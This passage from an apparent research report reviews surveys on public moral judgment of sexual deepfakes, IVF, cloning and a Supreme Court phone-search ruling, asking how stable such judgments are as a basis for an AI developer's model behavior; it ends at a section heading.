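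The consultancy Crest Advisory surveyed 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales for the police. Desroches, Hull and colleagues (2025), in *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes*, report that about 25% accepted or felt neutral about viewing, sharing, making or selling a sexual deepfake without the depicted person's consent. Paul, who covered the survey for the British broadcaster LBC, put the neutral group at 12%, which leaves about 13% who saw nothing wrong. But Paul's first sentence describes all 25% as thinking there is nothing wrong with sharing such images. A developer that sorts labels into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" also has to decide where to put neutral answers, and counting them as "acceptable" here would nearly double the accepting share.

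A press release from Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council, *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025), describes one of the survey's scenarios, in which someone makes an intimate deepfake of their partner, tells the partner about it, and shows it to other people after an argument. Of the respondents, 13% said this should be both legally and morally acceptable, and another 9% were neutral. The question asks about law and morality together, so a person who thinks the act is wrong but should be legal has no good way to answer it.

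In the Crest survey, 92% of respondents agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful, but about 25% were accepting or neutral, so at least about 17% called them harmful without rejecting them. Most respondents also thought having a phone stolen was more harmful than a sexual deepfake.

The survey also shows that a publication date can be misleading. Crest asked its questions in April 2025. In June, Parliament made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake without consent. A developer using Crest's report, published that November, would have been relying on judgments people made before the law existed.

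*Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations* (Eaton, Scott and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,925 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia. Participants saw a digitally generated nude image of a woman or man who was Black, East Asian or white. They rated how much the victim and the perpetrator were to blame and how much the victim was harmed, with separate ratings for making the image and for sharing it. Participants rated female victims as more harmed than male victims. American participants blamed victims more, and held perpetrators less responsible, than British and Australian participants did.

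The most recent survey, *It's still abuse* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026), also covered those three countries, with 7,231 respondents. About 2,400 came from each country, drawn from the online panels of the market research firm Sago, according to PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*. Respondents strongly condemned sexual deepfakes, and were harsher when the target was an intimate partner rather than a celebrity, and when the maker meant to distribute the image rather than keep it for personal use.

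The table sets out what each survey found about the main acts. A dash means that the survey reported no separate result.

| Survey | What people judged | Making | Viewing or seeking out | Keeping for private use | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kugler and Pace | Harm, blame and punishment | Extremely harmful; most wanted criminal penalties | – | – | With making, as harmful as spreading a real image |
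| Umbach and colleagues | Whether it should be a crime | Less serious than secret filming | Least serious act | – | More serious than viewing |
| Brigham and colleagues | Acceptability of a video of oneself | 90% unacceptable | 53% unacceptable | – | 94% unacceptable |
| Desroches and colleagues | Legal and moral acceptability | About 25% accepting or neutral, for all acts taken together | Included in the 25% | – | Included in the 25%; 22% for the partner scenario |
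| Eaton and colleagues | Blame and harm | Rated separately; more harm seen to women | – | – | Rated separately; more harm seen to women |
| Henry and colleagues | Acceptability | – | – | Less unacceptable than distribution | More unacceptable than personal use |

### Where the surveys agree

Wherever researchers asked whether sharing sexual deepfakes was acceptable or should be punished, most people condemned it. This held in more than ten countries and across different question wordings and recruitment methods, so it is unlikely to result from any one survey's design. People were more lenient about viewing or seeking out a deepfake than about sharing one in both surveys that reported the two separately.

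A model is least involved in sharing, though. When someone asks an image generator for a nude picture of a colleague, the model makes the picture and the user decides later whether to send it. The developer can't see that decision. It could apply the public's judgment about sharing, since any image the model makes may be shared, or the slightly less severe judgment about making, and either would favor refusing the request.

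The case of an AI search assistant asked to find an existing sexual deepfake is less clear. If the public is nearly evenly divided on this, a small shift in opinion could reverse what a retrained model does. The 53% in Brigham and colleagues' study includes nonsexual videos, and people objected more to seeking out sexual ones, so the majority against seeking out sexual deepfakes is probably larger. But the study was small and asked about videos of the respondents themselves. People may be more tolerant when the video shows someone else.

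### Partners, celebrities and respondents

The surveys' results seem to conflict on whether the relationship between the maker and the target matters. Umbach and colleagues found a difference of only 0.03 points on a four-point range, though they had expected people to be more lenient about deepfakes of celebrities. Henry and colleagues found more leniency towards deepfakes of celebrities than of partners. Brigham and colleagues summarize an earlier study by Fido and colleagues, which found more leniency towards deepfakes of celebrities than of other people, especially when the celebrity was a man. In Brigham and colleagues' own survey, however, respondents were more lenient towards partners than towards strangers.

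Differences in what respondents had to imagine explain most of this conflict. Brigham and colleagues always asked respondents to imagine themselves in the video, and compared videos made by a partner with videos made by a stranger. Some respondents said they would feel flattered, or that they trusted their partner not to show anyone. Their leniency towards partners disappeared when the maker meant to cause harm. Henry and colleagues compared different targets, so their respondents could think about a betrayed partner without imagining their own. Umbach and colleagues' near-zero difference is harder to reconcile with the other results. It may have arisen because they compared celebrities with "ordinary people" rather than partners, or because they asked about criminal law.

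Men were more lenient than women in several of the surveys. On Umbach and colleagues' scale, women rated viewing about 0.6 points more harshly than men did, and paying for a deepfake of an ordinary person about 0.4 points more harshly. In Brigham and colleagues' study, men's odds of rating the making of a video as more acceptable were about two and a half times everyone else's. Eaton and colleagues found that men saw less harm to victims and held perpetrators less responsible. Desroches and colleagues report that men under 45 were more likely to accept sexual deepfakes, as were people who watch pornography, feel positively about AI or hold misogynistic views.

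A team of labelers made up mostly of young men would therefore probably give a developer more lenient answers than the public would. Hiring more labelers of the same kind wouldn't help, because the difference is systematic. A representative sample wouldn't remove every bias either. American participants in Eaton and colleagues' experiment thought a deepfake of a woman harmed her less if she was Black than if she was white or East Asian. A preference model trained on a representative American sample could learn that difference too.

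A single survey can't show whether the age difference will make acceptance grow as younger people replace older ones, because the younger respondents may become stricter as they age. Even if they keep their views, the population turns over slowly compared with the life of a model.

### The pervert's dilemma

Making a sexual deepfake privately is harder to judge than sharing one. Carl Öhman, then a doctoral student at the University of Oxford, offered an explanation that he called the pervert's dilemma, and Malbas (2019) interviewed him about it in *Introducing the Pervert's Dilemma*. His argument starts from a case that Kirkpatrick (2026) also discusses in *Deepfakes at Face Value*. One person makes a sexual deepfake of another from pictures the other has posted publicly, using technology that guarantees nobody except the maker, not even the person depicted, can ever see the deepfake or learn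 that it exists. Öhman expects most people to say that the maker has done something wrong.

The dilemma arises because three plausible claims can't all be true:

1. It is wrong to make such a deepfake, even if nobody else will ever know.
2. It isn't wrong to have a sexual fantasy about someone and keep it to oneself.
3. If nobody else will ever know about either, there is no morally important difference between them.

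People who condemn sharing sexual deepfakes can point to the humiliation and lost jobs it causes. These harms are absent when the maker keeps the deepfake private, and it starts to seem like a fantasy on a screen. One of Brigham and colleagues' respondents reasoned this way about a stranger who makes a sexual video. The respondent disliked the idea but couldn't stop the stranger from fantasizing, or from writing or drawing the fantasy.

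Öhman's own solution rejects the third claim. The two acts may be alike in isolation, but sexual deepfakes belong to a wider system of technology, producers and consumers that reduces women to sexual objects. Öhman thinks a private act gets part of its moral significance from that system. This would explain why a deepfake of an actress might seem worse than one of a male politician. Kirkpatrick objects that a secret sexual deepfake would also wrong a rich, white, heterosexual man. If so, the oppression of women may explain why many cases are especially serious, but it can't be the only reason the act is wrong.

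Other philosophers base their case on control over one's identity. de Ruiter (2021) argues for a fundamental moral right to protection against manipulation of realistic digital versions of one's face and voice. Story and Jenkins, in a 2023 paper that Kirkpatrick discusses, defend a right not to have others tamper with one's social identity. Kirkpatrick replies that both accounts explain why spreading a deepfake is wrong but not why making one is, since an image that nobody sees can't alter how others view the person. Story and Jenkins accept this limit, saying it isn't obvious that someone who makes a deepfake and keeps it strictly private does anything inherently wrong.

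Kirkpatrick defends the first claim by arguing that people have an interest in deciding what others may do with their image, whether or not they suffer harm. He compares a deepfake to a forged check. Suppose someone owes you £50 and intends to pay, but you steal their checkbook and forge a check to yourself for that amount. You get only what you were owed, but you still wrong them, because only they had the right to authorize the payment. In his view, a deepfake similarly makes a person's face perform an act the person never authorized. It uses their own features as raw material, whereas a fantasy stays in the mind and a drawing interprets its subject. In *Claire Benn on Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, Stone summarizes Benn's related conclusion that using anyone's likeness in pornography requires permission, even if AI generated the images.

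The surveys give some support to Öhman's prediction about what most people would say. Brigham and colleagues asked respondents about a partner who secretly makes a sexual video for sexual pleasure, and told them to assume they didn't know about it. 82% still objected. But Öhman's case rules out a leak, and this scenario didn't. One respondent found it acceptable as long as nobody shared the video, and some of those who objected may have been thinking of the risk of a leak.

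The public doesn't seem to share Kirkpatrick's general principle. If using someone's features without permission were the main problem, people should also object to a harmless fake. Only 32% of respondents found it unacceptable for a partner to make a fake video of them playing a sport, for entertainment and without their knowledge. In Kugler and Pace's study, people judged nonsexual deepfakes less wrong when they were labeled, whereas Kirkpatrick holds that admitting to a forgery doesn't make it permissible. Most people appear to mind the sexual content in particular. This doesn't refute Kirkpatrick, since the public can be mistaken, but it matters to a developer that wants its model's behavior to be acceptable to the public.

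Kirkpatrick acknowledges that the argument reaches a stalemate between people who feel that private deepfakes are wrong and people who don't. People's answers about making deepfakes privately may therefore be less stable than their answers about sharing them, because answers to the kidney comparisons varied most where people found the choice difficult. Nobody appears to have tested this by asking the same people about a private deepfake twice.

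### Why the surveys show no trend

Different people answered different questions in these surveys, so they can't show whether public judgment has become harsher or more lenient, although the results alone could suggest that people had grown used to the technology. In 2021, Americans judged sexual deepfakes to be as harmful as real images spread without consent. In 2023, respondents in ten countries thought real images more deserving of punishment than deepfakes. In 2024, about 10% of respondents in the median scenario did not call it unacceptable to make a fake video. In 2025, about 25% accepted sexual deepfakes or felt neutral about them.

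Differences between the surveys are a simpler explanation for each step. The earlier comparison with real images covered harm and blame in one country, while the later one covered criminal law in ten. The rise from 10% to 25% compares Americans imagining a video of themselves with people in England and Wales judging what happens to others. Changing the details within a single survey had larger effects. In Brigham and colleagues' study, the share who called it unacceptable to make a video ranged from 32% for a partner's sports video to at least 82% for sexual ones.

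The ten-country survey and the 2026 survey are the closest to a repeat. Nicola Henry and Gemma Beard worked on both, and both covered Australia and the United States. But the published findings come from different questions, one about criminal law and the other about acceptability in particular scenarios. The ten-country survey built on an older Australian survey that did not ask about deepfakes.

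Polls about worry can't show whether moral judgments have changed. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) reports that 90% of its British respondents were concerned about deepfakes. About 60% of Crest's respondents were worried that someone would make a deepfake of them. In a German poll of 2,012 people in the summer of 2026, the internet industry association eco (2026) found that 28% thought it likely that someone would create damaging or abusive AI content about them. These are three different questions, and none is about whether the act is wrong. People can worry more about deepfakes because deepfakes have become more common, without changing their moral judgment of them.

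### How large a change a repeated survey could detect

Suppose Crest repeated its survey word for word with a new random sample of 1,700 people. For the 25% who were accepting or neutral, the usual margin for chance differences between the two surveys is

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75/1,700 + 0.25 × 0.75/1,700) ≈ 0.029

or about three percentage points. If opinion hadn't moved at all, the two results would differ by less than this 95% of the time. A smaller difference is therefore no evidence of drift. Nor does it rule drift out, because two surveys of this size would often miss a real change.

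| Real change in the population | Approximate chance that two surveys of 1,700 detect it |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 10% |
| 2 points | 27% |
| 3 points | 52% |
| 4 points | 77% |
| 5 points | 92% |

If acceptance grew by two points a year, surveys would need to be about two years apart to have a good chance of detecting the change. Many models would have been replaced by then. But if 75% of people now reject sexual deepfakes, a majority would still reject them twelve years later at that pace.

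Changes within a group are harder to detect. If 350 of the 1,700 respondents were men under 45, the margin for that group would be at least six points. Real polls also use online panels and adjust the results to match the population, which usually makes the true margin wider than the formula gives. To reduce the overall margin to one point, each survey would need about 14,400 respondents.

Interviewing the same people again would be cheaper. If 14% of the 1,700 reversed their answers, as in the week-long retest of moral dilemmas, the margin of error for the change in the overall share would fall to about 1.8 points. Crest's respondents would make a useful panel because they first answered before both the new criminal offence and the 2026 controversy over the chatbot Grok's edits of people's photographs. But a second round wouldn't show which of these events had changed anyone's mind.

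### Reddit discussions from 2018 to 2022

The closest thing to a time series comes from social media. *Moral intuitions behind deepfake-related discussions in Reddit communities* (Gamage, Ravinthran and Sasahara, 2023) analyzes 101,869 posts and comments about deepfakes from January 2018 to September 2022. It scores the text with a dictionary that links words to five moral concerns, including care and harm, loyalty and betrayal, and sanctity and degradation. Care and harm was the most common concern throughout, and language about harm and betrayal increased significantly in 2022.

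This might mean that Reddit users had become more critical of deepfakes, but a word count can't establish that. Someone who writes that a deepfake "harms nobody" uses the language of harm to defend it. The posts also covered every kind of deepfake, so news about fake videos of politicians could have increased talk of harm and betrayal without changing anyone's view of sexual images.

The people posting may have changed as well. Brigham and colleagues recount that more than 90,000 users joined an early Reddit community for making and sharing sexual deepfakes of celebrities and similar material before Reddit banned it. If enthusiasts leave and critics arrive, the average tone becomes more critical even if no one changes their mind. Reddit users also don't represent the public. *Are Deepfakes Concerning?*, a study of Reddit conversations from 2018 to 2021, found them broadly in favor of deepfakes,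 with some users selling the ones they made. During the same period, Kugler and Pace found overwhelming support among the general public for criminal penalties.

YouTube comments seem to have moved in the opposite direction. *Towards Understanding of Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2023) used software that rates the emotional tone of text and found that comments on deepfake videos became more positive from mid-2021 onwards. A comment that praises the technique of a face swap as "amazing" is scored as positive, whatever the commenter thinks about consent. One series shows more talk of harm and the other shows more positive comments, so a developer could support either view of public opinion by choosing which website to use.

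## Public judgment of IVF and cloning over decades

In vitro fertilization (IVF) and cloning were once as unfamiliar as sexual deepfakes, but polls have tracked opinion on them for much longer. In IVF, doctors fertilize an egg in a laboratory dish and place the embryo in a woman's womb. Cloning produces a genetic copy of an existing animal or person. Australians grew more favorable to IVF over twenty years, while Americans judged human cloning almost exactly as harshly in 2026 as in 2001.

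### Whether the public turned around on IVF

The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England on 25 July 1978. According to a popular account, the public was horrified by IVF until that day and then accepted it almost at once. Ronald Bailey gives this account in Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee!*, written when the IVF pioneer Robert Edwards won a Nobel Prize in 2010. His evidence is two polls. A 1969 Harris poll found that most Americans thought producing test-tube babies was "against God's will", and an August 1978 Gallup poll found that 60% approved of IVF. Bailey expects people to accept human cloning in the same way once the first healthy clone is born.

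According to the Center for Genetics and Society, people who want the public to get used to cloning and "designer babies" often cite a turnaround in opinion on IVF. The Center calls this a rewriting of history and says the public reacted to Louise Brown's birth with fascination and approval. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR?* also states that the hostile press coverage of 1978 did not reflect what most people thought.

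The questions in the two polls were too different to settle the dispute. Weber's review *Pandora's Baby* quotes a fuller account of the 1969 result from Robin Marantz Henig's history of IVF. According to that account, more than half of American adults believed that IVF, artificial insemination and surrogate mothering were against God's will and would encourage promiscuity. So the result covered not only IVF but also practices that can involve another man's sperm or another woman's womb.

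Gallup's 1978 question described a much narrower case. It is reprinted in an appendix to the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), prepared for the US health department. Interviewers explained that the doctor had fertilized a woman's egg with her husband's sperm, and that the baby had grown inside her and been born like any other. They then said that some people opposed the operation because it was "not natural", while others favored it because it let a husband and wife have a child when they otherwise couldn't. Asked which opinion was closer to their own, 60% chose the favorable one, 27% chose the unfavorable one, and 13% had no opinion. When Gallup asked people to imagine wanting a child and being unable to have one, 53% said they would undergo the procedure themselves.

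Differences like these can easily change the result by more than twenty points. In Australia in 1982, only 32% of people approved of surrogacy, while about three-quarters approved of IVF for married couples in polls from that period. People can also believe a procedure is against God's will without wanting to deny it to others. The Ethics Advisory Board's appendix also contains a Harris survey of 1,501 American women from the same week as the Gallup poll. Only 52% approved of the procedure, but 85% thought it should be available to married couples who couldn't otherwise have children. So at least a third of the women would allow couples to have a procedure they had not said they approved of.

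Respondents' support depended heavily on who the patients were. Only 21% would make IVF available to unmarried couples who lived together and couldn't have children, and 11% to lesbians or gay men. Weber is therefore wrong to say that 60% of adults in 1978 thought IVF should be available to anyone who wanted it.

So the polls don't establish a turnaround. They also don't show that the public approved from the start, because both 1978 surveys took place after people had heard about a healthy baby. *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* (Kiefer, 2003) notes that 93% of Americans knew the story by then. Before the birth, most people had probably given IVF little thought. The Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Engineering* (1972), which counted IVF as a form of genetic engineering, observed that the loudest critics were biomedical researchers, ethicists and philosophers, and that the general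 public had not yet reacted in a concerted way. Bernard Barber, who had visited Edwards's laboratory in 1973 as an ethics consultant, told the Ethics Advisory Board that concern had remained limited to small, knowledgeable elites.

There is better evidence that these elites changed their minds. *Robert Edwards*, an account of Edwards's path to IVF, describes how British medical bodies and the government moved from an almost visceral rejection of IVF to serious engagement with it. The shift began only after Louise Brown's birth, and Parliament took more than a decade to approve IVF. The sudden switch from revulsion to acceptance that Bailey describes fits neither group well, since the elites changed slowly and the public may never have been revolted.

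### Fourteen polls in Australia

*Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) reports 14 Australian polls between July 1981 and November 2001, each with about 1,000 respondents. In every poll, pollsters asked whether people approved or disapproved of the "IVF program for helping married couples who can't have children".

Approval was 77% in the first poll, fell eight points within a year, and reached 86% in 2001. It averaged 74.8% from July 1982 to January 1997 and 85.6% in the polls of 2000 and 2001. These pooled averages leave out the first two polls because their sample sizes were no longer available.

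Approval rose nine points in twenty years, or less than half a point a year. Over the sixteen-month model lifetime in the earlier example, it would have risen about 0.6 points, too little for an ordinary survey to detect. But the early fall was nearly as large as the whole rise. Kovacs and colleagues suggest it may have followed bad publicity about matters such as discarding spare embryos. The fall was probably real, because it was about twice the usual margin of error for comparing two polls of this size, although interviewing people in clusters of neighboring homes widens that margin somewhat. A developer that relied on judgments collected in July 1981 would have overestimated support for IVF for years, but would have been right about the majority view throughout.

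Approval of related practices changed at very different speeds.

| Practice | Approval in the earlier poll | Approval in the later poll |
|---|---|---|
| IVF for infertile married couples | 77% (1981) | 86% (2001) |
| Donating spare embryos to other couples | 45% (1982) | 65% (1993) |
| Surrogacy | 32% (1982, payment not mentioned) | 30% if commercial, 53% if altruistic (1993) |
| Donor sperm for single women | 18% (1993) | 38% (2000) |
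| Donor sperm for lesbian women | 7% (1993) | 31% (2000) |

Disapproval of embryo donation was 30% in both years, while the undecided share fell from 25% to 5%, so approval grew by as much as the undecided share fell. If the 1982 poll had required undecided people to pick a side, as most preference data collection does, some of the later growth in approval might have looked like people changing their minds.

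In Australia, approval of donor sperm for lesbian women rose by more than three points a year, about eight times as fast as approval of IVF. The procedure is the same whoever receives the sperm, so people had probably become more accepting of lesbian mothers rather than of the technique. Moral judgments about a technology can therefore change even after the technology has stopped changing, because people come to see its users differently.

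*High and growing disapproval of sex-selection technology in Australia* reports that about two-thirds of Australians disapproved of using IVF to choose a child's sex in both 2007 and 2016, but the share who strongly disapproved grew from 31% to 40%. A developer that recorded only "approve" or "disapprove" would have missed most of this change.

Americans seem to be about as divided over discarding embryos as they were in 1978. That year, 45% of the women in the Harris survey would have let doctors fertilize several eggs and discard all but one, and 40% would not. Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reports that in May 2024, 82% of adults called IVF morally acceptable and 10% called it wrong, but only 49% thought it acceptable to destroy frozen embryos created by IVF, and 43% thought it wrong. The two surveys questioned different groups in different words,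 so the similarity may be partly accidental, but Americans still had no consensus on embryos after 46 years of IVF.

### Twenty-five years of polls on cloning and stem cells

Nearly every May since 2001, Gallup has asked Americans whether cloning animals and cloning humans are morally acceptable or morally wrong. In 2002, it added a question about medical research using stem cells from human embryos. These cells can develop into many kinds of tissue, but extracting them usually destroys the embryo.

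| Practice | Acceptable in the first poll | Highest | Acceptable in 2026 | Wrong in the first poll | Wrong in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning humans | 7% (2001) | 16% (2018) | 9% | 88% | 86% |
| Cloning animals | 31% (2001) | 40% (2018) | 27% | 63% | 64% |
| Embryonic stem cell research | 52% (2002) | 66% (2018 and 2020) | 59% | 39% | 29% |

In all 25 surveys that asked about human cloning, between 81% and 90% of Americans called it wrong. A model trained on the majority's judgment in any of those years would still have matched it in every later one. But smaller changes in opinion could have misled forecasters. Acceptance rose from 9% in 2010 to 16% in 2018. At that pace, it would have reached 23% by 2026, but it fell back to 9%.

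The peak for animal cloning was even briefer. Acceptance was 32% in 2017, 40% in 2018 and 31% in 2019. If Gallup surveyed about 1,000 people each year, chance alone would rarely produce so large a jump. But acceptance of human cloning and stem cell research also peaked in 2018, so that year's sample may have been unusually permissive in general. A developer with only the 2017 and 2018 surveys could have mistaken the jump for a rapid shift in opinion. The fall from 34% in 2025 to 27% in 2026 could be misread in the same way, since no later survey has yet confirmed it.

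Opinion on stem cell research changed more, and in both directions. According to Gallup, acceptance rose 12 points between 2002 and 2007, then dropped from 64% to 57% in two years before recovering. It fell again from 63% in 2024 to 59% in 2026. Over that period, the share who called the research wrong stayed at 29% while the share with no opinion rose from 4% to 8%, so the recent fall looks more like growing uncertainty than growing condemnation. The fall may not be specific to stem cells, since Gallup also reports record lows in the shares who find birth control and gambling acceptable.

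### How technology can change moral beliefs

In *Technology and moral change*, Danaher and Sætra (2022) describe several ways technology can change what people believe is right or wrong. They count a change as moral only if the change is systematic rather than temporary, spreads through a wide population, and appears in people's moral language and in emotions such as guilt and shame. By this standard, the 2018 jump in acceptance of animal cloning was not a moral change.

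One mechanism Danaher and Sætra describe is pragmatic mediation, in which a technology changes people's choices by adding or removing options, or by changing the drawbacks and benefits of an act. They cite research on contraception, which made extramarital sex less risky. More people then engaged in it, and the taboo weakened. IVF added an option by letting many infertile couples have a child who was genetically their own.

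In hermeneutic mediation, a technology changes how people perceive something. An ultrasound scan, for example, shows a fetus as if it were separate from its mother, which encourages people to think of it as an independent being with rights. Television may have similarly changed how people saw IVF. *Looking into the Test Tube* describes a 1978 British program that repeatedly showed Louise Brown at six weeks old, with soft blonde hair and chubby limbs. These pictures associated IVF with family happiness rather than with scientists designing human life.

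Technologies can also have less direct effects, by changing institutions and the relations between people in different roles. Danaher and Sætra's main example is the disputed theory that the stirrup made mounted knights far more effective in battle, and that the feudal system, with its own ideas of honor and rank, then grew up to support them. The effects of IVF were smaller but similar in kind. Once doctors could keep embryos outside the body, people had to decide whether couples could donate them, whether another woman could carry them, and what to do with those left over.

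Danaher and Sætra then apply their approach to truth and trust. They argue that technology can make a value harder or easier to realize, let people substitute another value for it, make it seem scarcer or more abundant, and weaken the institutions that used to protect it. In their discussion of truth, convincing fakes make true information harder to identify, which may lead some people to stop caring about truth and others to prize it more because it has become scarce. The mechanisms therefore help explain a change after it has happened, but a developer can't use them to predict which way opinion will move.

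### Why opinion on IVF and cloning diverged

The most obvious reason the public approved of IVF is its visible benefit. In the 1978 Harris survey, 61% of the women who approved said the procedure helped people who wanted children. But describing a similar benefit did not win majority support for cloning. In Yankelovich Partners' *America* (1998), only 33% of Americans approved of cloning to give infertile couples more embryos and a better chance of conceiving, while 63% disapproved. The benefit made some difference, since just 13% approved of cloning to let parents have a twin of their child later. Bailey could reply that a benefit described in a survey is less persuasive than a healthy baby on television, but pollsters can't test this until somebody clones a person.

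People may also have accepted IVF because they met families who had used it. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that Australians' approval may have grown partly because IVF accounted for nearly two in every 100 births by the end of the period. *Increased Length of Awareness of Assisted Reproductive Technologies Fosters Positive Attitudes* reports that women who had known about such treatments for longer viewed them more favorably, but the cause could run the other way, because women who are open to fertility treatment have more reason to learn about it early. In Gallup's 1978 figures, approval was 75% among people who could explain the procedure and 53% among those who couldn't. Education may have increased both knowledge and approval, since approval was 74% among people who had been to college and 30% among those with only a grade-school education.

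Opinion about a technology can change without personal contact. Acceptance of embryonic stem cell research rose by 12 points between 2002 and 2007, before doctors had treated anyone with such cells. A technology can also come into use without becoming more accepted. Companies now clone pets and livestock, yet Americans are no more accepting of animal cloning than they were in 2001. But few Americans have knowingly met a cloned animal, so personal contact may still affect opinion.

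Another explanation is that people accept a technology when they learn it doesn't hurt anyone. In 1978, 63% of the women in the Harris survey would have prohibited IVF until further tests determined its effect on birth defects. Healthy births could relieve that worry, but they had no bearing on the objection that discarding an embryo destroys a human life. This would explain why support for IVF became so broad while opinion on embryos stayed divided. This explanation fits the polls better than the others, but it remains a conjecture because nobody asked the same people about harm and approval year after year.

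Comparing IVF with human cloning can't distinguish between these explanations, because each predicts the same difference between the two. IVF produced a visible benefit, came into wide use, brought many people into contact with the families it helped, and usually resulted in healthy children, whereas human cloning has done none of these things.

Part of the change may have come from younger people replacing older ones rather than from experience with IVF. In 1978, 71% of Americans under 30 favored IVF, compared with 65% of those aged 30 to 49 and 47% of those aged 50 and over. If everyone had kept their view and each new generation had resembled the under-30s of 1978, overall support would have risen by roughly six points in twenty years as older people died. That is about two-thirds of the rise in Australia, although age differences there may not have been the same. To find out how much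 contact and benefit matter, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after someone they know has a child through IVF.

### Comparison with an act that has an unwilling victim

IVF is a poor guide to how people will come to judge sexual deepfakes. The adults involved in IVF usually want the treatment, and the harm people feared most, harm to the child, mostly didn't happen. Sexual deepfakes harm the people they depict, who never agreed to them. As these deepfakes become more common, more people will know someone who has been hurt by one. If familiarity changes opinion by showing people who is harmed, it could make them condemn sexual deepfakes more strongly, even though it reassured them about IVF.

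Nudification also differs from Danaher and Sætra's example of contraception, which reduced the risks for the people having sex. A nudification site saves effort for the person who makes the image but does not reduce the harm to the person depicted. The taboo might therefore weaken among people who make or view such images but not among those who identify with the victims.

Most people condemn human cloning, as they do sexual deepfakes. But Americans have held their judgment of cloning for 25 years without anyone cloning a person, whereas sexual deepfakes are already widespread. The steady opposition to cloning shows that people can hold a nearly unanimous judgment for decades, but not that such a judgment would survive if the act became common.

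Embryo research and animal cloning both affect beings that can't consent, which makes them somewhat closer to sexual deepfakes. But many supporters of embryo research deny that an embryo can be wronged, while nobody doubts that a colleague shown in a deepfake is a person. Embryo research also promises cures for other people, and a sexual deepfake has no comparable benefit.

Sex selection is the most useful parallel, although it doesn't involve the same kind of victim. Australians overwhelmingly approve of IVF for infertile couples, but they have become more strongly opposed to using it to choose a child's sex. People could likewise become comfortable with AI photo editing while condemning its use to undress a colleague in a picture more severely than they do now. A developer that asked only whether AI photo editing is acceptable would see approval rising and could relax its model's refusals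 for the uses that the public had come to judge more harshly.

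## How a court ruling and repeated headlines moved moral judgments

Researchers can't tell from polls taken years apart, like those on IVF, which event changed people's minds, because too many other things happen in between. They can learn more by tracking people's judgments as they hear a particular piece of news. One team surveyed Americans just before and after a surprising Supreme Court ruling on phone searches, and again one and two years later. Another repeatedly sent people the same headlines about wrongdoing over two weeks.

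### The circularity problem

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts police searches. Since the Supreme Court's 1967 decision in Katz v. United States, police conduct has counted as a search if it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society recognizes as reasonable. Police generally need a warrant for a search.

This test may be circular, because the law protects what people expect, and those expectations may depend on the law. Suppose judges let the police read email without a warrant. People hear about it and stop expecting their email to be private. In the next case, the judges find that people no longer expect privacy and conclude that the first ruling was right. *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (Kugler and Strahilevitz, 2017) lists many judges and law professors who have worried about this. In a 1979 case, the Supreme Court imagined the government announcing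 on national television that police could enter any home without a warrant. Nobody could then expect privacy at home, so the Court said that judges would have to ask what people are entitled to expect instead of what they do expect.

Kugler and Strahilevitz distinguish a strong version of the problem, in which a well-publicized ruling changes people's expectations quickly, from a weak version, in which expectations change over decades as the ruling alters police behavior and popular culture. They think only the strong version undermines the use of surveys in court. If expectations take decades to adapt, a survey still measures what the public thinks rather than its reaction to the latest ruling.

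A developer that trains models on public judgment could create the same kind of loop. Suppose 55% of people condemn a type of photo edit, and the developer trains its image generator to refuse it. Some users may take the constant refusals as a sign that the edit is wrong. In some experiments, an AI has already changed people's moral views. The developer's next survey would then partly measure the effect of its own model.

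How much the loop matters depends on how long each change lasts. Living with the model might raise the share of people who condemn the edit from 55% to 58%. If the share falls back to 55% by the next survey, the loop has no lasting effect. If the increase lasts and each new model adds another three points, the share reaches 70% after five models, even though nobody has learned anything new about the edit.

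### Four surveys around one ruling

On 25 June 2014, the Supreme Court ruled in Riley v. California that police need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested, except in emergencies. Courts had long let police look through an arrested person's wallet or briefcase, and federal appeals courts had often treated phones the same way. The ruling was unanimous, easy to understand and front-page news, so it was a good test of whether a privacy ruling can change public expectations.

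Kugler and Strahilevitz had commissioned a survey in advance, guessing that the decision would come at the end of the Court's term. They then ran three more, recruiting a new sample of American adults each time. Respondents imagined that police had arrested someone for possessing cocaine or for attempted murder. They considered eight ways of searching the person's phone, such as reading the list of recent calls, and eight physical searches, such as opening packages in the person's car. For each search, they answered two questions:

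- Would the arrested person reasonably expect the police to do this? (five-point scale)
- Does the Constitution let the police do it without a warrant?

The table gives the results for phones, with higher scores meaning that respondents expected more privacy.

| Survey | People | Expectation of privacy (1 to 5) | Share of phone searches thought to need a warrant | Had heard of the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
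| Two weeks before (June 2014) | 700 | 2.79 | 66% | – |
| One week after (July 2014) | 751 | 3.00 | 72% | 40% |
| One year after (May–June 2015) | 1,399 | 2.74 | 66% | 21% |
| Two years after (July–August 2016) | 1,294 | 2.78 | 65% | 22% |

A week after the ruling, expectations of privacy had risen by 0.21 points, about 5% of the scale. Answers about physical searches didn't change significantly. The rise came from the 40% who said they had heard of the ruling, who averaged 3.19. Everyone else averaged 2.88, which was not significantly different from the level before the ruling.

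News of the ruling probably caused most of the difference. If people who follow court news had cared more about privacy all along, those who hadn't heard of the ruling should have scored below the earlier average for the whole public, but they scored slightly above it.

A year later the effect was no longer detectable, even among people who said they knew about the ruling. The samples were large enough that the published standard errors allow a lasting rise of at most about 0.08 points after one year and about 0.12 after two. Most of the first rise therefore disappeared, though a small part may have survived.

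Some expectations changed more without any ruling. Respondents also rated whether it would violate people's reasonable expectations of privacy if police secretly switched on a laptop's webcam. The average was 4.03 before the Riley phone ruling, 4.02 just after it and 3.75 two years later. This fall was larger than the rise after Riley. Kugler and Strahilevitz conclude that Riley can't have caused it, since the average barely changed in the week after the decision. Their study therefore doesn't prove that privacy expectations in general are stable.

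### Opinions about an act and beliefs about the law

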